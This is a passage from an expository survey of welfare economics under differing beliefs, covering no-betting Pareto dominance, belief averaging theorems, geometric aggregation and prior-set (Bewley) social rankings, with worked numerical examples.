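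Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, chooses a standard between these two. The shared belief may be hypothetical, but it has to agree with people's actual beliefs about any event to which they all give the same probability. His example is a bet about whether a pillow contains goose down, feathers or polyester. Both parties give goose down a probability of 10 percent. One gives feathers 10 percent and polyester 80 percent, and the other reverses those two figures. If it is goose down, both gain $30 by reselling the pillow. If it is one of the others, the person who guessed right gains $10 and the other loses $100. Each expects

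$$0.1\times30+0.8\times10-0.1\times100=1$$

dollar from the bet. If both instead gave goose down 70 percent, feathers 20 percent and polyester 10 percent, both would still gain, so the bet passes the no-betting test. Qu objects that this belief contradicts the one thing they agree on. With goose down held at 10 percent, their combined expected gain is $0.1\times60-0.9\times90=-75$ dollars, so at least one of them must lose.

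| Change | No-betting | Belief-consistent | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit trade | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Oil bet | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Agnes's company | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ada's company | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Pillow with three possible fillings | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Anything that passes the unanimity criterion also passes the other two, because everyone would gain if they all shared any one person's actual belief, and that belief is consistent with whatever they all agree on. (The table requires strict gains at the shared belief, as Qu's theorem does. His formal definition only requires that nobody lose, so the oil bet would pass at a shared belief of one half.) Both stricter tests require the planner to know people's beliefs, so they lack the main practical advantage of the no-betting test.

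### Condemning a bet outright

These three criteria only stop the planner from ranking the oil bet above the status quo. None of them ranks the status quo higher, because Ann and Bill both prefer the bet. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, want to be able to call some bets bad. They begin with a $100 bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, over whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz was 90 percent sure that it did, and Wilson was 90 percent sure that it didn't. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

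Under the *belief-neutral* criterion, the planner treats every weighted average of the stakeholders' beliefs as reasonable. An allocation is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some feasible alternative, which may vary with the belief, would make someone better off and nobody worse off. It is efficient if no reasonable belief yields such an alternative. Under Stiglitz's belief, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Wilson to him and destroys a pillow, so both would do better if Wilson handed over $80. Under Wilson's belief, Stiglitz should hand over the $80, and a suitable payment exists for every belief in between. The bet is therefore inefficient, and leaving the pillow alone is efficient. Brunnermeier and colleagues also offer a version that adds up everyone's utilities using fixed weights, but a planner who cannot compare people's utilities has no basis for choosing those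 weights.

Under this criterion, Alice and Bob's original allocation of fruit is inefficient and the allocation after their trade is efficient. Leaving Agnes's company unfunded is inefficient, because the deal with Barry helps both of them at every belief from 30 to 90 percent. But the deal may be inefficient too. Agnes dislikes risk and Barry doesn't mind it, so at any shared belief both would prefer that he buy her out for some fixed sum, if he can afford it and she would still do the work. The oil bet, surprisingly, is efficient. The bet is free, and Ann and Bill are risk neutral, so at any shared belief it just moves expected money from one to the other, and no alternative could help one without hurting the other. If the bet had a fee, or if Ann and Bill were risk averse, it would be inefficient.

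Some cases remain unclassified. Suppose Wilson had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and that destroying a poisonous pillow was worth $100. The bet would create value under his belief but waste a good pillow under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in cases like this.

### Fewer rankings, and chains of them

All the pairwise tests rank fewer policies than ordinary Pareto dominance, which already ranks few, so more options stay on the frontier. The tests don't help a planner choose between the oil bet and the status quo. They also don't favour undoing an existing bet, because the parties would object.

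Gilboa and colleagues regard this caution as a virtue. Economists accept the Pareto criterion so widely that it makes sense to change it as little as possible and to drop a ranking only when no shared belief could justify it. A planner loses little by giving up those rankings, since unanimity in such cases was weak evidence that everyone would benefit. A planner can condemn the pillow bet under the belief-neutral criterion only by setting aside what the two men want, which requires being sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted.

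A less obvious difficulty is that no-betting dominance isn't transitive. Gayer and colleagues give an example with these utilities:

| Policy | Ann: state 1, state 2 | Bill: state 1, state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Partial change | 2, −1 | −3, 2 |
| Full change | 4, −4 | −4, 4 |

If Ann gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and Bill gives it 1/3, both prefer the partial change to the status quo and the full change to the partial one. They would also both prefer the first step if they shared a probability between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second if they shared one between 3/5 and 2/3. But no shared probability would make both prefer the full change to the status quo, because Ann's would have to be above 1/2 and Bill's below it. A planner who approved each step separately would therefore end up approving a bet.

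This cannot happen if people start with riskless wealth and each step only redistributes existing money, because the first step would then be a bet and would fail. But public policies usually change the total, so the planner should also compare the final policy with the starting point. The unanimity criterion doesn't have this problem, since it uses the same beliefs at every step.

### Supporting beliefs that nobody holds

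A planner may also be uneasy about approving a change on the basis of a belief that no stakeholder finds plausible. Gilboa and colleagues describe a change whose effects on Amy and Bruce depend on which of three states occurs. Amy prefers the change if state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce prefers it if state 2 is more likely than state 1. Amy's probabilities for the three states are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce's are 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375, so both want the change. Any shared belief that supports it must make state 2 more likely than state 3. Neither of them believes this, and no average of their beliefs implies it. But the probabilities 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 would support the change, and they are close to Amy's and Bruce's own. Gilboa and colleagues argue that once we accept that at least one of the two is wrong, we can't rule out that both are.

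That reply is convincing for small differences but much less so for large ones. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. Both start with 2 units of income. A joint project would give her 3 and him nothing in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. In a third state, which both consider impossible, each would get 4. The project passes the no-betting test only because of that third state. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that adding a state in which the new policy brings everyone eternal bliss would let any unanimous preference pass. This follows from the theorem, because one state in which everybody gains satisfies the condition for every set of weights. The result of the test therefore depends on which states are listed, and someone who wants a policy approved has a reason to add more. They answer that people can agree on what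 is possible more easily than on what is likely.

Qu's criterion blocks the bliss state because everyone gives it a probability of zero. But the criterion relies on exact agreement. If one party to his pillow bet raised the probability of goose down from 10 percent to 11 and lowered that of polyester from 10 percent to 9, the parties would no longer agree on the probability of any uncertain event. Any shared belief would then be admissible, including 70 percent for goose down, and the bet would pass. A better rule would exclude beliefs far from anything that a stakeholder finds plausible, but somebody would have to choose the cutoff.

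### Overriding a voluntary bet

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks why society should stop two investors who both know they are trading only because they disagree, if nobody else is harmed. He also asks what justifies singling out beliefs when other things also affect people's attitudes to risk, and how officials could tell a bet from a hedge. According to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), he worries that if dealers had to work out their customers' motives, trading would slow down and people would find it harder to protect themselves against risk.

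A trade that fails the no-betting test is not necessarily prohibited, and Gilboa and colleagues are wary of recommending policy. They think restrictions are easiest to justify for institutions that manage other people's money. Someone who bets their own savings can claim a right to act on their own judgement, but the members of a pension fund have not chosen the beliefs its managers bet on.

Brunnermeier and colleagues defend intervention on grounds that a libertarian might accept. Libertarians generally let people do as they like unless they harm others. Stiglitz believes that the bet will probably cost Wilson $100, so by his own beliefs he is harming Wilson, and the same holds for Wilson. But Wilson agreed to the bet, and most libertarians think that consent removes the complaint. One of the three economists disagreed with calling this harm an externality. What the three call "collective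 paternalism" doesn't apply to a lone investor who puts all her savings into one company, and it allows bets that people make for fun, which a planner can identify by asking.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* presents a more formal objection. Suppose a regulator accepts every trade between people with identical beliefs, and any combination of unrelated trades of that kind. Suppose also that whenever it accepts a combination of two unrelated trades, it would accept each of them alone. The only policy that meets these conditions is to allow everything. No-betting dominance violates the last condition. If Ann and Bill combine their oil bet with an unrelated deal that is certain to earn them 50 cents each, both would expect to gain from the package if they shared a belief of one half, so the package passes although the bet alone would fail. It seems reasonable to reject the last condition,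 because attaching a bet to a sound deal shouldn't make the bet acceptable. But the example shows how easily people could get around the test. A regulator would have to examine each part of a package separately, which is difficult when the package is a long bill whose parts affect one another.

Objections about freedom of contract have less force when the planner is choosing a policy for everyone. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty (2025)* describes one group of voters that favours a constitutional amendment and another that opposes it. Each group believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side, so both support a two-thirds majority rule. At most one group can be right about the numbers. A planner who gives their agreement no weight doesn't prevent anyone from making a contract or spending their own money. The planner may still adopt the rule, but needs a reason that doesn't depend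 on both groups expecting to win.

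## Social rankings built from averaged beliefs and utilities

No-betting dominance doesn't rank the duel against calling it off. An economist commenting on other people's trades can leave such options unranked, but a city that must put its only new park near Ann, near Bob or nowhere has to choose, because doing nothing is one of the options. If the city settles such cases one pair at a time, it also risks the chain of approvals that ends in a bet. A planner who gives every policy a score can always choose, and a ranking by score has no cycles.

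To score policies by expected utility, the planner needs one set of probabilities and one utility function for the whole group. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa and colleagues derive the form of both from a weak version of the Pareto principle.

### The averaging theorem

Call a policy an *agreed lottery* if all stakeholders give the same probability to each of its possible outcomes, whatever else they disagree about. The *restricted Pareto condition* says that if every stakeholder is indifferent between two agreed lotteries, the planner must be indifferent too. Suppose that the stakeholders and the planner all maximise subjective expected utility, and that events can be divided as finely as one likes. Then the condition holds exactly when, apart from a constant in the utility function,

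$$p_0(E)=\sum_i b_i\,p_i(E)\ \text{ for every event } E,\qquad u_0=\sum_i a_i\,u_i,$$

where $p_0$ and $u_0$ are the planner's probabilities and utility function and the $b_i$ add up to 1. The planner's belief is a weighted average of the stakeholders' beliefs, and the planner's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

The result about utilities again follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because agreed lotteries exist for any list of probabilities. The result about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition doesn't mention the events that people dispute. Its proof starts with an event to which every stakeholder gives a probability of one half, and shows that the planner must also give it one half. A planner who thought the event more likely than not would prefer a bet that gives a good outcome if the event happens to one that gives the same outcome if it doesn't, although every stakeholder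 is indifferent between the two bets.

Now take an event that people dispute. Ann gives the governing party in the distant country an 80 percent chance of winning, and Bob gives it 20 percent. Suppose they also disagree about whether there will be a drought, with Ann at 20 percent and Bob at 80. Toss a fair coin, and pay a prize if it lands heads and the party wins, or if it lands tails and there is a drought. Ann and Bob each put the chance of a prize at

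$$\tfrac12\times0.8+\tfrac12\times0.2=\tfrac12.$$

So the planner must too, which means the planner's probabilities for the election and the drought must add up to 1. Combining other events in this way shows that the planner's probability for an event can depend only on the stakeholders' probabilities for it. It also shows that if every stakeholder's probability for one event is the average of their probabilities for two others, the same must be true of the planner's. Only a fixed weighted average of the stakeholders' probabilities meets both conditions.

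The weights therefore can't vary with the subject. A planner who trusted Ann about politics and Bob about the weather would give both events a probability of 80 percent, which the condition rules out. This is a drawback, because it usually makes sense to rely on whoever knows more about a topic.

Applying the theorem to the duel with equal weights gives each man an even chance of winning. The average utility is $(1-5)/2=-2$ whoever wins, against 0 for no duel, so the planner rejects a fight that both men want. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already noticed that a panel of experts might all prefer one option while another ranked higher on their average probabilities and utilities, and he thought the averages were right. Averaging also lets the planner be neutral about both the election and the site of the park, which ex ante Pareto ruled out.

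### What the weights have to settle

Probabilities share a scale, so doubling Ann's utilities does not change the average of her and Bob's beliefs. The weights on their beliefs depend on whose judgement is considered more reliable, and can be chosen without comparing Ann's and Bob's well-being. Choosing the weights on their utilities does require that comparison, as it did when Ann and Bob gave the reform the same odds and still disagreed about it.

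The duel happens to be a case where the utility weights hardly matter. Let $w$ be the first man's share of the utility weight and $q$ the planner's probability that he wins. The duel then scores

$$12\left(w-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)-2.$$

At $q=\tfrac12$ this is −2 for every $w$, because an even fight gives each man an expected utility of −2. Even a planner who fully adopts the first man's estimate of 90 percent approves the duel only if that man's utility gets more than eleven twelfths of the weight.

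The theorem also allows some weights to be zero or negative, because its condition covers only indifference. A dictatorship still satisfies that condition. Extra conditions from Harsanyi and Mongin make all the weights positive. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* gets non-negative weights from a different condition, which counts unanimity only under beliefs that society considers reasonable.

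### Fixing the weights

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, argues that leaving the weights open can make the 2004 theorem almost empty. If there are at least as many people as outcomes, some combination of their utility functions will usually equal any utility function the planner likes. Brandl therefore looks for one rule that covers every possible set of preferences, and imposes six axioms on it:

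- *Restricted monotonicity*: suppose the planner is indifferent between two policies while Carol doesn't care about anything. If Carol comes to prefer one of them, and her new belief gives each policy's outcomes the same odds as the planner's belief did, the planner must now prefer it too.
- *Independence of redundant acts*: suppose a set of policies is so rich that, for any policy outside it, some policy inside is equally good for everybody. The planner's ranking within the set must depend only on people's preferences within the set.
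- *Faithfulness*: if nobody cares about anything, neither does the planner.
- *No belief imposition*: nobody can make the planner adopt their belief unless the others' preferences would have led to it anyway.
- *Continuity*: small changes in preferences have small effects.
- *Anonymity*: swapping people's names changes nothing.

With at least three people and four outcomes, the only rule that meets all six averages the beliefs with equal weights and adds up the utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. (The theorem leaves out cases where everyone's tastes are either identical or exact opposites.)

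The axioms fix the weights in stages. Restricted monotonicity and faithfulness imply the restricted Pareto condition, so the planner must combine beliefs and utilities linearly. When Carol stops being indifferent, the planner's new belief must be a mixture of the old one and hers, which leaves the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's unchanged. Adding the continuity and no belief imposition axioms means that each person's weights can depend only on that person's own preferences. Independence of redundant acts then makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal.

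The second axiom replaces Arrow's independence condition, under which the planner can consider only how people rank two options when comparing them. Brandl relaxes this condition because of a case with three policies. The first gives one person an expected utility of 1 and the other 0, the second does the reverse, and the third gives both the same amount between 0 and 1. Arrow's condition requires the same ranking whatever that amount is, though the third policy looks like the worst when it is close to 0 and the best when it is close to 1.

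On the rescaled utilities, each duellist values winning at 1, no duel at 5/6 and dying at 0. One man wins and the other dies, so the duel scores 1 in total, while no duel scores about 1.67. A rival rule from the economist Yves Sprumont adds up the same rescaled utilities but uses each person's own probabilities. The duel is then worth 0.9 to each man, or 1.8 in total, so it ranks above no duel. Sprumont's rule satisfies the full ex ante Pareto principle, but, as Pivato and Tchouante point out, the planner's ranking no longer follows expected utility.

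Brandl's equal weights determine how one person's utility counts against another's by treating the gap between best and worst outcomes as equally large for everyone. That is hard to defend when a decision matters greatly to some people and very little to others. Brandl accepts that unequal weights could allow for this, but somebody would then have to choose them.

### When people agree because each lacks the other's information

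Both theorems assume that it is safe to follow people's preferences when they agree about probabilities. Mongin's urn example showed that this may not be safe when people have private information. Mongin and Pivato (2019) call this problem *complementary ignorance* in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. Brandl illustrates it with a race between three horses that everyone initially considers equally likely to win. One bet pays two people a dollar each if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and another pays them the same if horse 3 wins. The first person privately learns that horse 1 cannot run, and the second privately learns that horse 2 cannot.

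| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's belief | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second person's belief | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| What they jointly know | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both people give each bet an even chance of paying, so they are indifferent between the bets. The restricted Pareto condition then makes the planner indifferent too, even though horse 3 is the only horse left in the race.

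Mongin and Pivato's own version is worse, because the stakeholders strictly prefer the wrong bet. Someone draws a card from a pack with one Joker. Alice learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob learns that it is not from a red suit. Each is about 96 percent sure that it is an ordinary card and wants to bet on that, although their combined information shows that it is the Joker. Their preference also passes the no-betting, belief-consistent and unanimity tests, since both would want the bet under either person's beliefs.

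One reply, as with the urn, is that people with a common interest can share what they know. Brandl makes this point and adds that many disagreements, probably including the duellists', don't come from private information. Another reply is that the averaging rule is meant only for the beliefs people hold before they learn anything. Mongin and Pivato answer that planners almost never encounter such beliefs, and that the distinction between prior knowledge and new information is partly a matter of convention.

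Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition can often see the problem. Alice gives black suits a probability of zero and Bob gives red suits zero, so the planner can work out that the card is the Joker. This seems decisive against averaging in this example. Knowing people's beliefs helps less when their information only makes an event unlikely, because a low probability may reflect either evidence or temperament.

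### Geometric averaging

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects to agreement that rests on bad foundations, even when nobody has private information. Suppose everyone is confident that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some think government advisers said so and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Everyone may then prefer to stay in the EU, but their shared belief about the economy results from conflicting beliefs about the advisers.

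Dietrich's remedy is to require the planner to follow unanimous indifference only when everybody has the same beliefs about everything. He adds a continuity condition and a requirement about learning. If everyone learns that some event has happened, the planner's new preferences must be the old ones updated by Bayes' rule, which means discarding the states now ruled out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. For any fixed set of tastes, the rules that satisfy all three conditions still add utilities with weights, but they combine beliefs by multiplying:

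$$p_0(s)=c\prod_i p_i(s)^{\beta_i},\qquad \sum_i\beta_i=1,$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights this is the geometric average of the stakeholders' probabilities, rescaled.

A variant of the duel shows why ordinary averages fail the learning requirement. In this version, the second man doesn't mind dying, so his utility for losing is 0 instead of −5. The average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. There are three possible states: the first man is the stronger fighter, the second man is, or the second man has a better weapon, which would win him the duel. The first man gives these states probabilities of 85, 5 and 10 percent, and the second gives them 15, 15 and 70 percent. Both then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

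| Planner's belief | First man's chance before | First man's chance after | Duel's score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the men's new beliefs | 0.50 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Update the old average | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Geometric average | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

A planner who averages would plan to allow the duel if the weapon turned out not to exist, but would forbid it after learning that it doesn't. The first man gave this news a probability of 90 percent and the second gave it 30 percent, so updating the original average shifts the belief weights from equal to three quarters and one quarter in the first man's favour. Averaging the two men's updated beliefs instead makes the weights equal again. Letting the weights depend on people's beliefs doesn't fix this inconsistency unless one person gets all the weight. Geometric averages avoid it because they depend only on the ratios between each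 person's probabilities, and ruling out one state leaves the ratios between the others unchanged.

They also solve the horse race. Each person's zero probability rules out a horse, so horse 3 gets a probability of 1. But a zero has the same effect when it comes from stubbornness, so anyone with a positive weight can eliminate a state by refusing to believe in it. If every state gets a zero from someone, no average exists. Dietrich assumes there is at least one state nobody excludes, on the grounds that no one can have conclusive evidence against the truth.

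The result also depends on how the planner divides up the states. If the states record only whether horse 3 wins, both people give it a probability of one half, and the geometric average is also one half. Now suppose that two people each start with equal odds on the three horses, see separate and independent evidence, and both arrive at 80 percent for horse 3 and 10 percent for each of the others. Their combined evidence would justify about 97 percent for horse 3, but the ordinary and geometric averages both stay at 80. The geometric average reaches the correct figure only if the states also record what each person saw. Ordinary averages don't change when someone splits or merges states. Dietrich concedes this advantage but replies that people's own probabilities tend to shift when the states they are asked to consider change, so neither method is stable in practice.

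Geometric averaging can also change a probability that everyone agrees on, which the restricted Pareto condition doesn't allow. If one person gives the horses probabilities of 10, 40 and 50 percent and the other gives them 40, 10 and 50, both give horse 3 a 50 percent chance, but their geometric average gives it about 56 percent. Dietrich conjectures that a continuous rule can satisfy both his learning requirement and the restricted condition only if it takes the planner's beliefs from one person. His theorem doesn't apply when there are exactly two states, and it doesn't determine the utility weights. These can be negative unless the planner also follows unanimous preferences, not just unanimous indifference, when everyone has the same beliefs.

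### Following unanimity only about chance

The planner can also give up deriving social beliefs from a Pareto principle. Mongin and Pivato divide each state into two parts. People may disagree about the probabilities of the first, such as the result of an election, but they all assign the same probabilities to the second, such as the result of a coin toss. Their Pareto principle applies only when the disputed part is held fixed. The planner therefore follows Ann and Bob if they both prefer tossing a coin for an indivisible benefit to splitting its value, but need not follow them if they both want an election to decide where the park goes.

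Suppose everyone, including the planner, maximises expected utility. If the Pareto principle applies only to policies that depend on the coin, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities. The planner adopts the stakeholders' shared probabilities for the coin and may hold any belief about the election. Extending the principle to policies that depend on the election would bring back the earlier impossibility result.

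Complementary ignorance about the horse race no longer misleads the planner, because the race belongs to the disputed part of the state. However, this framework treats uncertainty as objective whenever people assign the same probabilities, which two people with different evidence could do by coincidence. A coin toss is a better example of objective uncertainty than a horse race, because there is a physical reason to expect people to agree on its probabilities.

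Pivato and Tchouante use such a reason. It goes back to Henri Poincaré's account of why people can be confident about the odds on a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it works. Suppose the state is next year's rainfall, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Ann thinks high values are more likely, with probability density $2x$, and Bob thinks low values are more likely, with density $2(1-x)$. Consider the event that a given decimal digit of the rainfall figure is 5 or more.

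| Digit | Ann's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Third | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |

Later digits bring the probabilities arbitrarily close to one half, and the same holds for anyone whose beliefs have a continuous density. Pivato and Tchouante call this *almost-objective uncertainty*. Their Pareto principle applies only to what people prefer in the limit, as policies depend on later and later digits. It again makes the planner's utility a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities and doesn't restrict the planner's beliefs. The theorem also covers many stakeholders who can't settle on a single probability for each event. The comparisons are hypothetical, since nobody can measure rainfall to the twentieth decimal place, but under this principle the planner has to defer to people only where their disagreements have almost vanished.

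Both approaches treat how to weigh people's interests as an ethical question and which probabilities to use as a factual one, and Pivato and Tchouante see no reason why one theorem should answer both. Separating the questions gives the planner a lot of freedom in choosing probabilities. If Ann and Bob agreed that the governing party had an 80 percent chance of winning, a planner who put it at 10 percent would violate neither principle.

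Pivato and Tchouante therefore offer a second principle for beliefs alone. It applies to policies with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better, so a unanimous preference can reflect only what people think is likely. If the stakeholders and the planner maximise expected utility, the planner's belief must again be a weighted average of the stakeholders' beliefs. But Alice's and Bob's bets on the card have this form, so the second principle brings back the problem of complementary ignorance. A planner can reject the second principle and keep the first, but must then get the probabilities from evidence about the world, which may support more than one answer.

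## A planner who does not know which probabilities are right

Climate scientists use several models of how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas will cause, and the evidence doesn't single out one of them. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine the European Commission choosing a climate policy on behalf of the French and British governments. The French think the probability that warming reaches 4°C under the policy is between 10 and 50 percent, and the British think it is between 40 and 60 percent. Each range is a *prior set*, the probability distributions (priors) that someone treats as plausible because they cannot defend any single one.

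### Better under every prior

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for comparing policies with a prior set. A person with utility function $u_i$ and prior set $P_i$ finds policy $f$ at least as good as policy $g$ when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(g(s))\quad\text{for every } p\in P_i.$$

If some priors favour $f$ and others favour $g$, the person doesn't rank $f$ against $g$. Someone who follows Bewley's rule meets every requirement of subjective expected utility except ranking every pair. If the set contains only one prior, the two theories coincide.

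In the first example, Ann preferred reform to the status quo if she put its chance of success above one third. Suppose she considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.5 plausible. Reform is then worth between 3.2 and 5 to her, compared with 4 for the status quo, so she can't rank the two policies.

A planner who combines Bewley's rule with the Pareto criterion therefore has two reasons to leave policies unranked. The stakeholders may disagree with each other, and each stakeholder's own priors may rank the policies differently. Danan and colleagues rank one policy above another only if every stakeholder finds it at least as good, so one undecided person can block a ranking. This requirement avoids the cycles described earlier. When Ann put the chance of success at exactly one quarter, the status quo dominated reform. With her range of 0.2 to 0.5, it no longer does, and reform returns to the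 frontier even though nobody has come to favour it. The status quo still dominates the moratorium, which is worse for both people in both states.

### Whose priors the planner may use

Suppose that the planner also follows Bewley's rule, and that for each stakeholder there are two outcomes that only this stakeholder cares about. Danan and colleagues prove that the planner satisfies the Pareto principle exactly when, apart from a constant in the utility function,

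$$u_0=\sum_i\theta_i\,u_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_0\subseteq\bigcap_{i:\,\theta_i>0}P_i.$$

The weights $\theta_i$ are non-negative and not all zero. The first part is Harsanyi's theorem again. Under the second, the planner may use only priors that everyone with a positive weight considers plausible, so the Commission must use only probabilities between 40 and 50 percent.

To see why, suppose the Commission also considered a probability of 60 percent plausible. Compare a fund that pays only France, and only if warming reaches 4°C, with a guaranteed payment to France. The French government values the fund's payment at 1 and the guaranteed payment at 0.55. The French prefer the guarantee, since they put the probability of 4°C warming at 50 percent at most, and the British are indifferent. But at 60 percent the fund is worth more than the guarantee, so the Commission would not rank the guarantee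 above it, contrary to the Pareto principle. The same argument with a British fund rules out probabilities below 40 percent.

If the French range were only 10 to 30 percent, the ranges would not overlap and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. When everyone has a single prior, the sets overlap only if all the priors are the same, which is the earlier impossibility result. That result holds even if the planner can leave policies unranked.

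When the sets overlap, the Pareto principle is much safer than it was for people with single beliefs. If everyone prefers a policy under every prior in their own set, they all prefer it under any prior they share, so a shared belief supports the agreement. The duellists' sets can't overlap, because no shared belief would make both men want to fight.

Keeping only shared priors also works well when each person has part of the evidence. In the three-horse race, if each person's set contains every prior consistent with what they know, the only shared prior makes horse 3 certain to win. But as with geometric averages, people gain influence by claiming to be sure. If the British insisted on exactly 50 percent, the Commission would have to adopt that figure, whether the British had better evidence or were only more confident.

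For cases without overlap, Danan and colleagues apply the principle to a pair of policies only when everyone has the same tastes over their possible outcomes. In the simplest case, each policy can lead only to a good or a bad outcome, and everyone agrees which is which. The planner's priors must then lie in the *convex hull* of the individual sets, which contains all weighted averages of priors that somebody finds plausible. The Commission's range can therefore run from 10 to 60 percent at most. These limits stay the same if the French range shrinks to 10 to 30 percent, and the Commission may then use 35 percent, which neither government finds plausible.

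The belief-neutral criterion is the special case in which each person has one prior and the planner uses the whole hull of those priors. This is why it leaves some policies unranked, as Mudekereza's *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out. Danan and colleagues' restricted principle sets only an upper limit on the planner's set of priors, so a planner may use a smaller set, or even a single prior, to rank more policies.

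A planner who must choose can instead complete the ranking. Danan and colleagues show that any transitive and suitably continuous way of doing so scores each policy by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over the prior set, with weight $\alpha$ on the lowest. The weight measures caution and may vary from policy to policy. Suppose a sea wall is worth 10 to the group if warming reaches 4°C and −2 if it doesn't, compared with 0 for no wall. If the probability of 4°C warming ranges from 10 to 60 percent, the wall's expected utility ranges from −0.8 to 5.2, so the planner builds it if $\alpha$ is below about 0.87. These theorems don't determine $\alpha$ or the $\theta_i$ in the group's utility.

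### Priors that are more plausible than others

A prior set treats everything inside it as equally plausible and everything outside as impossible to take seriously. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows for degrees. Each person has a function $c_i(p)$ that is zero for the most plausible priors and larger for less plausible ones, and finds $f$ at least as good as $g$ when

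$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(f(s))+c_i(p)\ \ge\ \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(g(s))\quad\text{for every } p.$$

Here $c_i(p)$ is how much worse $f$ may be under $p$ without losing the ranking. Bewley's rule is the case where $c_i$ is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

If the planner's preferences also have this form, the Pareto principle requires the planner's function $c_0(p)$ to be at least $\theta_i\,c_i(p)$ for every person and every prior. The planner must find some prior most plausible, with $c_0(p)=0$, so everyone with a positive weight must find that prior most plausible too. Suppose both governments take the whole range from 10 to 60 percent seriously to some degree, but the French find 45 percent most plausible and the British find 46. The Commission then has to ignore one of the governments, even though their views are almost the same.

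These preferences can fail to be transitive, because small tolerances add up. If $c(p)=1$, someone may accept $f$ over $g$ when $f$ is 0.8 worse under $p$, and $g$ over $h$ when $g$ is 0.8 worse, but not $f$ over $h$, which is 1.6 worse. Intransitivity does not cause the trouble, since Nakamura shows that a planner who follows Bewley's rule, and so has transitive preferences, still needs priors that everyone with weight considers most plausible.

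The same restrictions follow from two weaker principles. One is to respect unanimous preferences about outcomes that are certain, and the other is to respect a person's preference whenever nobody else cares which policy the planner chooses. So the impossibility doesn't depend on people betting against each other. The case of Mary and her cup of coffee already cast doubt on the second principle, because a planner who defers to her about the cups has to adopt her beliefs about them, however mistaken everyone else thinks she is.

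Limiting the Pareto principle to cases where people share tastes doesn't help in the way it did for prior sets. The tolerance $c_i(p)$ is measured in units of utility, so rescaling a person's utilities changes it. The planner therefore can't combine people's beliefs separately from their tastes. Nakamura leaves open whether some other reasonable weakening would work.

### When nobody can rule a policy out

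Bewley's rule leaves many people undecided, and a planner has to decide how to count them. Kurata and Nakamura's condition is that the planner must not find one policy at least as good as another if no stakeholder does. This caused no trouble when people were unsure only about their own tastes, but the results are much worse when people are unsure about probabilities, as *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows.

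In their example, Ann and Bob compare a reform with a status quo that gives each 0. In state 1 the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in state 2 it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both consider any probability of state 1 from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

| Probability of state 1 | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
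| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Ann would gain from the reform at a probability of 0.8, and Bob would gain at 0.2, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the condition, the planner must not find it so either. Yet a planner who weights Ann and Bob equally expects the reform to lower average utility by 20 under every prior.

Reserved judgement is therefore poor evidence of consent. Ann withholds her objection because state 1 might be likely, and Bob withholds his because state 2 might be, but the two states can't both be likely. Their agreement is spurious, like the duellists', even though they have the same set of priors.

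Changing the weights helps only by nearly excluding somebody. If Ann has share $w$ of the weight and state 1 has probability $p$, the reform scores

$$200\left(w-\tfrac12\right)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)-20,$$

which is positive for some plausible $p$ only if one person has more than five sixths of the weight. More generally, Kurata and Nakamura prove that if each person has some outcomes that only they care about, a planner who meets the condition can give several people weight only if they all share one and the same single prior. Otherwise, one person's tastes decide everything.

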